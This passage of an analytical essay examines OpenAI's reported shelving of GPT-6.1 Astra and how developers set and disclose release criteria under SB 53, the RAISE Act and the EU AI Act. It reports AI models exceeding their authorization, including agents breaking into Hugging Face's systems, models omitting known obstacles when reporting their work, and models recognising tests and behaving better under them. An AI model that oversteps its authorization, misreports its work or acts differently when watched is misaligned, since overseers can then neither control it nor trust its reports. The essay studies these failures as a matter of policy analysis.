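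Jain also described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", which NDTV Profit says includes a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. A persistent model is more useful, but it may also look for a way around an obstacle that its user put there on purpose. OpenAI could presumably make a model that asks permission at every difficulty, but few customers would want it. The company is therefore partly deciding how much inconvenience its customers will accept when it sets its limit on unauthorized actions.

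*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She said it also didn't quite meet the bar in how it told users about its work. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that she said OpenAI has an extremely high standard for safety and alignment when it ships a model to users.

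That remark suggests a lower standard for models that only employees use. But according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain also said that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". OpenAI had a separate check for internal use of the previous model, which its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes as "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Jain's reported remarks don't make clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra had passed a similar check, or whether OpenAI's staff kept using it after the company cancelled the launch.

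### Where was the bar?

The published accounts of the decision contain no test score for GPT-6.1 Astra and no figure that it had to reach. The tests OpenAI ran on its predecessor give some idea of the likely ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model respects warnings, whether it declines to exploit a honeypot (a temptation planted by testers), deception in coding work, and what the model does when its search tool is broken. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, also ran alignment evaluations.

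OpenAI did publish one result about whether its models stay within scope. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorization. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while the GPT-6 Astra model did so 0% of the time.

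GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor had a failure rate of 0% on this test, so the new model could only match that result or do worse. If OpenAI required a new model to be no worse than the last one, a handful of failures on this test could have blocked the release. If OpenAI tolerated some fixed rate of unauthorized actions, the model may have failed far more often. Jain's remarks fit both readings, since she compared the model with its predecessor and also spoke of a bar. She may equally have meant an overall judgment about many tests, with no numerical threshold for any of them.

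Developers can have good reasons for not using a single number. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining fixed tests with observations of models in use and with AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests become less informative as models learn to recognise them. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a score from such a test would be a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves for customers. But models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models. This evidence favours a criterion based on comparison with an earlier model over one based on an absolute rate of misbehaviour.

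### The framework in force that day

On 28 September, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was still in force alongside the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI wrote that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". Neither required a model to reach a given level of honesty or obedience before release.

The Preparedness Framework could still have led to the same decision indirectly. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and its successor may well have had similar abilities. If so, OpenAI had to show before release that its safeguards were sufficient. A model that used outside services without permission would have weakened any argument that relied on it to follow instructions, so OpenAI would have had to rely more on other protections, such as monitoring. If those were also insufficient, the framework would have required OpenAI to hold the model back.

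But Jain did not give that explanation in the reported interview. She did not link the model's faults to deaths or large-scale damage, or mention a capability threshold. Her concern about how the model reports its work would also apply to a model that could not hack. The Frontier Governance Framework's exploratory tiers for loss of control are closer to this concern.

OpenAI's executives therefore refused the release at their own discretion, not because the framework required it. If they had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October with the same faults, a critic would have had to show that those faults left a risk of severe harm, not just that the model misled its users.

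OpenAI came close to acknowledging that its written rules were out of date. On the day it cancelled the launch, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. "We're working on a framework to codify these practices," the company wrote. However, the post is about training, and rules for continuing to train a model need not cover whether to sell it.

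### The model that came next

OpenAI gave no new date for GPT-6.1 Astra and turned to making future models safer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI says its tests of whether models conceal or misrepresent such obstacles are tests for misleading users. OpenAI had held back a model in September partly because of how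 it reported its work, yet a model it released in November was worse than GPT-6 Astra on one measure of such reporting.

This could have a good explanation. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much less honest than GPT-6.2 Astra, or its unauthorized actions may have been the more serious problem. Leaving out an obstacle may also be a milder fault than claiming work that was never done. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring for misaligned behaviour by November, so it may have judged that the same fault was now less dangerous. It may also have relaxed its standard. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need the September scores, the November scores on the same tests, and the rule OpenAI applied each time. The comparisons that thezvi quotes are all with GPT-6 Astra, the last model OpenAI had released, not with the one it withdrew.

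When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it cannot have been applying a strict rule that a new model must do at least as well as the last released one on every alignment test, because Astra would not have met it.

thezvi draws a gloomier conclusion from the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. If he is right, a model that only matches its predecessor's scores may be less trustworthy than its predecessor. A criterion that stays the same on paper could then become easier to pass from one model to the next without anyone at OpenAI deciding to relax it.

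### Earlier decisions of the same kind

OpenAI had promised in 2025 to let deception block a launch, but did not put the promise in its framework. On 25 April that year, ten days after publishing the revised Preparedness Framework, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

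OpenAI described what had gone wrong in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it had to rely on qualitative evidence.

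This promise covers at least one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone who remembered the post could have predicted in September 2026 that OpenAI might not release a deceptive model, but not how deceptive it would have to be, because OpenAI had named the kinds of behaviour that count without setting a limit for any of them. A customer who read only the two frameworks would not have seen the promise, which appears in a post about one failed update.

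In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, for defensive security work. In the system card, it attributed this decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and stated explicitly that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. OpenAI's reported remarks about GPT-6.1 Astra contain no such statement, so outsiders have had to work out for themselves how OpenAI's decision relates to its framework.

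Restricting access also leaves more to check than cancelling a launch does. Partners can describe what they received, and Anthropic published test results for others to discuss. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-6 Astra to Anthropic's approach and noted that the abilities of Mythos had attracted regulatory scrutiny. Regulators could hardly have scrutinized a model whose existence Anthropic had kept secret.

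A developer can also describe its bar so generally that outsiders learn little from it. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to let the public download. Aidan Clark, who led the work, called the model's capabilities phenomenal but wrote that "our bar for an open source model is high", according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. He wanted a model the company could be proud of "along every axis", which could include safety, speed, quality or how well the model compared with a rival's. The same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced an open model that reportedly beat one of OpenAI's on several coding tests. There is no evidence that this influenced the delay, but Clark's bar was broad enough to allow for it.

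### Fixed, adjustable and after-the-fact criteria

These cases differ in when the company settled on its criterion, which affects what outsiders could later check. A company can write down a criterion and fix it before testing begins, write one down but keep the power to adjust it, or decide how to judge the results only after seeing them.

A fixed criterion is the easiest to check, even if it stays secret until after the decision. Larkfield could lodge a dated copy with a lawyer before testing Wren. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the document that would change if anyone altered a word. When Larkfield later released the text, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the company had not rewritten its rule. They would still need the test results to know whether Larkfield had followed the rule, and some assurance that it had not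 lodged several rules and revealed only the convenient one.

If a developer can adjust a criterion, an outsider can learn little from its final text. They also need to know what changed, who approved the change, and whether that person had already seen the model's scores. Larkfield might raise a limit because it discovered that the test wrongly counted harmless actions as violations, or because Wren had failed and was about to launch. The new text would look the same either way, and an outsider would need the company's dated internal records to tell which reason applied.

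If the company forms its view only after seeing the results, outsiders have no earlier rule to compare with the decision. They could still ask whether the stated reasons match the evidence and, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, whether the company treated similar models alike. Consistency over several launches would be some evidence of a real standard. But no two models have the same faults, so a company can nearly always point to a difference that justifies a different decision.

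Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview appears to belong to this last group, since Anthropic presented it as a response to the capabilities the model turned out to have. OpenAI's 2025 promise on deception fixed the subjects in advance but left the judgment for later. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is harder to place, because "bar" suggests a standard that already existed, but people also use the word for one they recognise only when something falls short of it.

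### One limit, three verdicts

Even a written numerical limit can leave much undecided. Suppose Larkfield has an internal rule that Wren may take unauthorized actions in at most 2% of test runs. Staff give Wren 500 long jobs, and it takes unauthorized actions in 15 of them, or 3%.

Wren's true violation rate could be within the 2% limit despite this apparent failure, because 500 runs are only a sample of how it behaves. Another 500 might produce 11 violations or 20. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%, which includes 2%. The interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

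Whether Wren passes now depends on what Larkfield meant by its rule. Someone who reads only "at most 2%" could reasonably interpret it in any of the ways below.

| Decision rule | Most violations allowed in 500 runs | Verdict on Wren's 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The rate in the test must not exceed 2% | 10 | Fail |
| The whole interval must lie below 2%, so the test gives good evidence that Wren is within the limit | 3 | Fail |
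| Wren fails only if the whole interval lies above 2%, so the test gives good evidence that it is over the limit | 16 | Pass |

The strictest version allows 3 violations and the most lenient allows 16, although both use the same 2% limit and the same statistical method. They differ in who bears the burden of proof. Uncertainty counts against release if Larkfield must show that Wren is safe enough, but in favour of release if its safety staff must show that Wren is too dangerous. In the second case, running fewer tests makes it easier to pass. Larkfield could settle this case by testing more. If 5,000 runs also produced violations 3% of the time, the interval would narrow to about 2.6% to 3.5%, and Wren would fail under all three rules.

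Now suppose Larkfield had chosen the simplest rule, which compares the test rate with the limit. Under that rule, Wren fails. The next morning, an executive argues that 2% was always too strict for jobs this difficult, and the company raises the limit to 4%. Wren now passes with the same 15 violations, and Larkfield announces that it has met a demanding internal standard for staying within scope. The announcement is true, but customers cannot see that the standard was different on the day of the test. Comparing versions of the published framework would not reveal this either, because the framework has not changed.

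Publishing the score would not solve this by itself. If the system card reported 15 violations in 500 runs, readers could judge whether 3% was acceptable, but they would not know that Larkfield had thought it unacceptable a day earlier.

The company could also keep the limit and repeat the test. If Wren's true violation rate is 3%, a new set of 500 runs has about an 11% chance of producing 10 or fewer violations, and the chance of at least one such result in five attempts is about 46%. A company that ran the test five times and kept the best result could then truthfully say that its model had passed a 2% limit set in advance. An outsider would need a record of every attempt, as well as the rule, to detect this.

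### When extra criteria can only add caution

Developers have a good defence of unpublished criteria, and it applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. If a model must meet an internal condition as well as every published one, the internal condition can only block a release that the published ones would allow. At worst, it adds no protection. If Larkfield raises its limit on unauthorized actions from 2% to 4%, or to 100%, the public still has all the protection the framework promised. On this view, at its meeting the morning after the test, Larkfield withdrew a protection that it had never offered to anyone.

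The GPT-4o episode strengthens the defence. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy, so a company bound to consider only criteria it had written beforehand would have had no ground to stop the update. The expert testers' unease was OpenAI's best warning. Any list of release criteria will omit some faults that nobody has yet seen, and a company should be able to act on them when they appear.

But the defence works only if the published conditions still apply in full. It fails if Larkfield lets Wren's excellent record of staying within scope make up for filters that fall short of the published rule. The same thing can happen less openly where the published condition is a matter of judgment, as it is at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group can legitimately consider a model's good behaviour when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient, so a strong result on an unpublished alignment test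 could persuade the group to accept weaker safeguards elsewhere without breaking or waiving a published rule.

The argument also assumes that customers rely only on the framework. When an executive tells the press that the company holds its products to an extremely high standard, some customers will rely on that statement when they give a model access to their files and accounts. They are worse off if the company quietly lowers that standard, even though it was never in the framework.

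Refusing a release is not always the cautious choice, because customers keep using the old model, which may be easier to trick into helping an attacker. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra appears to have been better behaved than the model OpenAI withheld, so customers probably lost little safety by keeping it. In another case, an internal criterion about how a model reports its work could block the release of a more secure model. The company would then have to decide whether the new model's faulty reporting mattered more than the old model's weaker security.

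## Laws that require a developer to follow its own framework

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the company breaks it. The Act itself does not limit how dangerous a model may be. New York will apply a similar law from January 2027. The European Union relies more on a regulator, which receives criteria and evidence that the public may never see.

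### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

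Only large developers must write a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the section on civil penalties names only large developers, so it states no penalty for smaller ones that breach these duties.

SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

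A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The subject closest to a release decision is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy".

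Under the statute, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. A limited release to vetted customers would count, but giving outsiders access mainly for testing would not. By the time it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, usually in the system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot use a records request to obtain the summaries sent to that office.

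### Changing the rules and describing them

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the earlier case, Larkfield lowered its filter requirement on Monday and released Wren on Tuesday, and it could wait three weeks before publishing the new figure. SB 53 does not specify which version Larkfield had to follow on Tuesday. The attorney general could argue that the published text applied until Larkfield replaced it, since the duties to comply and to publish concern the same document. Larkfield could answer that the 30 days would serve little purpose if a change had no effect until publication.

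The company may also redact its framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. A criterion can therefore be both secret and binding. If Larkfield writes its limit of 95 into the framework and redacts the number, it presumably must still comply with that limit, and the attorney general could later compare it with the test logs.

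SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer must not make such a statement about whether it has followed its framework. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If Larkfield's staff miscount the blocked attacks despite careful checks, the company has a defence. An executive who says the filters passed, and sincerely believes it, but never looked at the results may meet only the first condition.

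### A penalty of up to $1 million

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties cannot sue over a failure to comply. A customer or competitor who suspects a breach can complain to the attorney general, who does not have to act.

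The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies the law covers. If Larkfield's revenue is $50 billion a year, the penalty is 0.002% of that, or less than 11 minutes of revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, it would be 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17.5 hours of revenue.

SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so the total penalty depends on how a court counts them. If releasing Wren with weak filters is one violation, Larkfield risks $1 million. If every day on the market is a separate violation, 90 days could cost $90 million, which is only 0.18% of its revenue. The penalty section allows only monetary penalties, so it gives the attorney general no way to stop a release.

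He does not appear to have brought a case under that section by early December 2026, although critics say OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact. In November, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the caption of its complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

### Unpublished criteria under SB 53

The statute never mentions unpublished release criteria. Some of its provisions nevertheless settle how it treats them, while others leave room for argument.

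| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer breach SB 53 by withholding a model that its framework would allow? | No | Text: the duty is to comply with the framework, and SB 53 contains no duty to release |
| Does it breach SB 53 by releasing a model that its framework would block? | Yes | Text |
| Does it still breach SB 53 if the framework lets executives accept the remaining risk? | Probably not | Interpretation of the framework as well as the statute |
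| Must it publish the thresholds it uses for catastrophic risk? | Probably, at least in outline | Interpretation |
| Must it publish criteria that concern only quality, cost or customer satisfaction? | Probably not | Interpretation, with strong support from the definition of a framework |

SB 53 helps the public most when a developer has let a looser criterion override a clear rule. If the rule requires Wren to block 95 attacks and Larkfield releases it after it blocks only 90, Larkfield breaks its duty to follow its framework. The attorney general could argue that its claim to have "met internal standards" is also misleading. An outsider who suspects what happened can now report it to the attorney general, who can sue.

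But SB 53 also gives Larkfield a reason to make its rule less precise. The law prescribes the subjects that a framework must cover but not how strict the company must be on any of them, so developers that make more precise commitments take on more legal risk. A framework that requires filters to be "appropriate" carries much less legal risk than one that requires them to stop 95 attacks.

The duty to describe how a company decides to deploy a model is harder to apply. The Legislature defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so on the natural reading Larkfield can leave out the part of its scorecard that measures customer ratings. A critic might reply that an account of the deployment decision is incomplete if it omits a scorecard that can change the result. This objection is much weaker if the scorecard can only block a release,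 but it is persuasive if a high score can excuse weak filters, because the scorecard then helps determine whether the safeguards are adequate.

Even for catastrophic risk, a description of how the company "approaches" a subject might not have to include every number. Larkfield could disclose that it tests Wren on simulated networks without revealing that 30 successful break-ins count as High capability. The attorney general has a better argument under the clause on thresholds, which refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and so suggests that the framework should describe the ones the company actually applies.

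OpenAI's bar for GPT-6.1 Astra is a borderline case. Evading a user's control is one of the three routes to catastrophe listed in SB 53, but it counts only if it could cause harm on the scale the law describes. A limit on unauthorized actions therefore belongs in the framework if OpenAI uses it to prevent a disaster of that size, but probably not if OpenAI uses it only to stop the model from editing the wrong customer's files. One test could serve both purposes. OpenAI could point out that Jain's reported explanation mentioned no catastrophic harm, while the attorney general could cite the Frontier Governance Framework, which discusses unauthorized action under loss of control.

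If Larkfield does not release Wren but its staff keep using it, the Office of Emergency Services should still receive a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of that use. The state might then learn of a danger unknown to the public, but it would not necessarily learn why Larkfield cancelled the launch.

OpenAI has two frameworks, and the one it named for California law omits the promise in its Preparedness Framework to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI could argue that it must comply only with the document it named. The attorney general could reply that the Preparedness Framework also consists of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so it meets the statutory definition whatever OpenAI calls it. The ban on misleading statements applies either way, because it covers anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.

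### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that became law the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes brought the act closer to SB 53 by adding the same $500 million revenue test and cutting the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

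The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the duty to comply, the 30-day deadline for publishing changes and the good-faith exception. The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
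| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the regulator accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can add to the duties | The Legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, by regulation |

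New York's wording would make it harder for Larkfield to publish a general account of its release decisions while withholding the thresholds it uses. A statement of principles can explain how a company "approaches" a decision, but a detailed description of how it "handles" one should include the steps it takes.

The new office could matter more in the long run. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps require developers to file their release criteria confidentially, or to report when they abandon a launch over safety concerns, although a developer might object that such a rule exceeded the law's purposes. Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must identify their main owners and name people who will answer the regulator's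 questions.

New York has not created a general inspection system. The final law omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Private parties cannot sue under the law.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A company cannot escape that duty by writing a weak framework. One way to show compliance is to sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a separate chapter on safety and security.

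The Code covers release decisions in more detail than either American law. Signatories commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to judging whether a model's risks are acceptable. They must then use that judgment to decide whether to develop the model, put it on the market or use it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must include measurable risk tiers, which companies define in advance based on what models can do. Companies should release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level, but each company chooses that level for itself. In CSET's view, setting the level beforehand ensures that companies "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions".

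That could have stopped Larkfield from raising its limit on unauthorized actions the morning after Wren failed the test. If the limit was a criterion for systemic risk, Larkfield could not raise it then and still claim to have judged Wren by criteria set in advance. It could probably still tighten or relax the limit for later models, since the Code treats the framework as a document that companies keep up to date. If the limit only protected product quality, the Code's rules on acceptance criteria would not apply to it.

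Signatories must also send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report includes the company's identification and analysis of systemic risks. The Code asks companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore have a criterion on file, and ask about it, when the public doesn't know it exists. But a company that abandons a model before launch may never have to send a report on it.

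The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With revenue of $50 billion, Larkfield could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But the Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act, and departing from a voluntary code is not automatically a breach.

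### Who checks whether a company complied?

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it makes nobody responsible for routinely checking whether developers follow their frameworks. It does not require third-party audits, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, had included in an earlier bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener thinks such provisions might return under the next governor.

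California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but the two laws it passed in September 2026 do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Illinois's frontier AI law does require audits.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that publication and incident reports themselves produce evidence. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, so that officials can check the claims and write better laws later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, likewise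 calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The reply is partly persuasive. Once Larkfield has published its rule of 95 attacks and reported Wren's results, people can compare the two, and a false statement in either could bring a penalty. A member of the public can report an incident that the company has overlooked. Employees who work on these risks can also go to the attorney general, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation for doing so.

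But incident reports will not reveal most breaches. SB 53 counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count. If Wren goes on sale with filters that stop 90 attacks and nobody is hurt, Larkfield has no incident to report. Even an attack like the one on Hugging Face might fall outside the definition if it injured no one, caused less than $1 billion in damage, and didn't involve that kind of deception.

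The state can demand evidence once it suspects a breach, but getting it may be slow. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company answered subpoenas largely with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The allegation is untested, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

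Ziosi and colleagues agree that California needs to do more. They want stronger arrangements for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government. They therefore defend SB 53 as an early stage in regulation, and their defence depends on the state acting on the evidence it collects. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

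On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would go considerably further. The state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. If legislators adopted these proposals, a developer could no longer protect itself by writing a vague framework, because the state's minimum would apply anyway. A company could still keep a criterion stricter than the minimum private unless the new standards required disclosure.

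### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could remove these duties by passing a law that overrides, or "pre-empts", them. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency may therefore already be able to displace some of its requirements by contract, without a new statute.

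Opponents of state regulation have so far failed to get a general override through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the vote, the order and a March 2026 White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

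The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which a federal regulatory scheme would pre-empt laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has had more success through political pressure. In February it told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

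Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, states could not add "new substantive obligations" for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. SB 53 might survive because it is already in force, but Newsom's proposals for independent testing would be in serious doubt.

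On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal floor instead. States could keep any law more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and the summary leaves open who would decide which law is more protective. Laws on release criteria could be hard to compare this way. A federal law might require developers to give a regulator all their criteria in confidence, while California requires them to publish only some. People would probably prefer the federal rule only if they trusted the regulator.

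The technology industry argues for a single standard mainly on grounds of cost and consistency. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that states might define AI products differently and that small companies would find compliance hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions. The concern about small companies applies less to SB 53's framework duty than to many AI laws, because that duty covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

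Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, argued at the same debate that states need to respond as the technology changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of a proposed freeze on state laws. He accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks SB 53 covers. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

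Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what AI legislation will follow, but they think states may move faster than Congress.

### Does compelled disclosure violate free speech?

A developer could also challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. Courts usually let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, such as ingredients, but are more suspicious when a state makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

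Two decisions from 2024 would help a developer that wanted to challenge SB 53 in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against part of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report how their products might harm children. SB 53 similarly requires companies to describe their policies and summarize their risk assessments.

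California could answer that those laws pushed companies to take positions on lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Many of the required disclosures are also factual, such as whether outside evaluators took part in testing. A rule that made a company explain why it considered a risk acceptable would be harder to defend, because the explanation is a judgment. A law that required developers to publish every release criterion would be even harder to defend, because many criteria have nothing to do with catastrophic harm.

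No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 53 is constitutional. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broader AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court decided their cases.

A successful challenge to one part of SB 53 would not necessarily void the rest, because the Legislature provided that the other parts would remain in force. The ban on false and misleading statements would be the easiest part to defend, since states have long punished businesses for deceiving the public. But if that ban survived and the duty to publish did not, a developer could reduce its legal risk by withdrawing its framework and saying as little as possible about safety.

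## Who decides what a framework means: two disputes over OpenAI's thresholds

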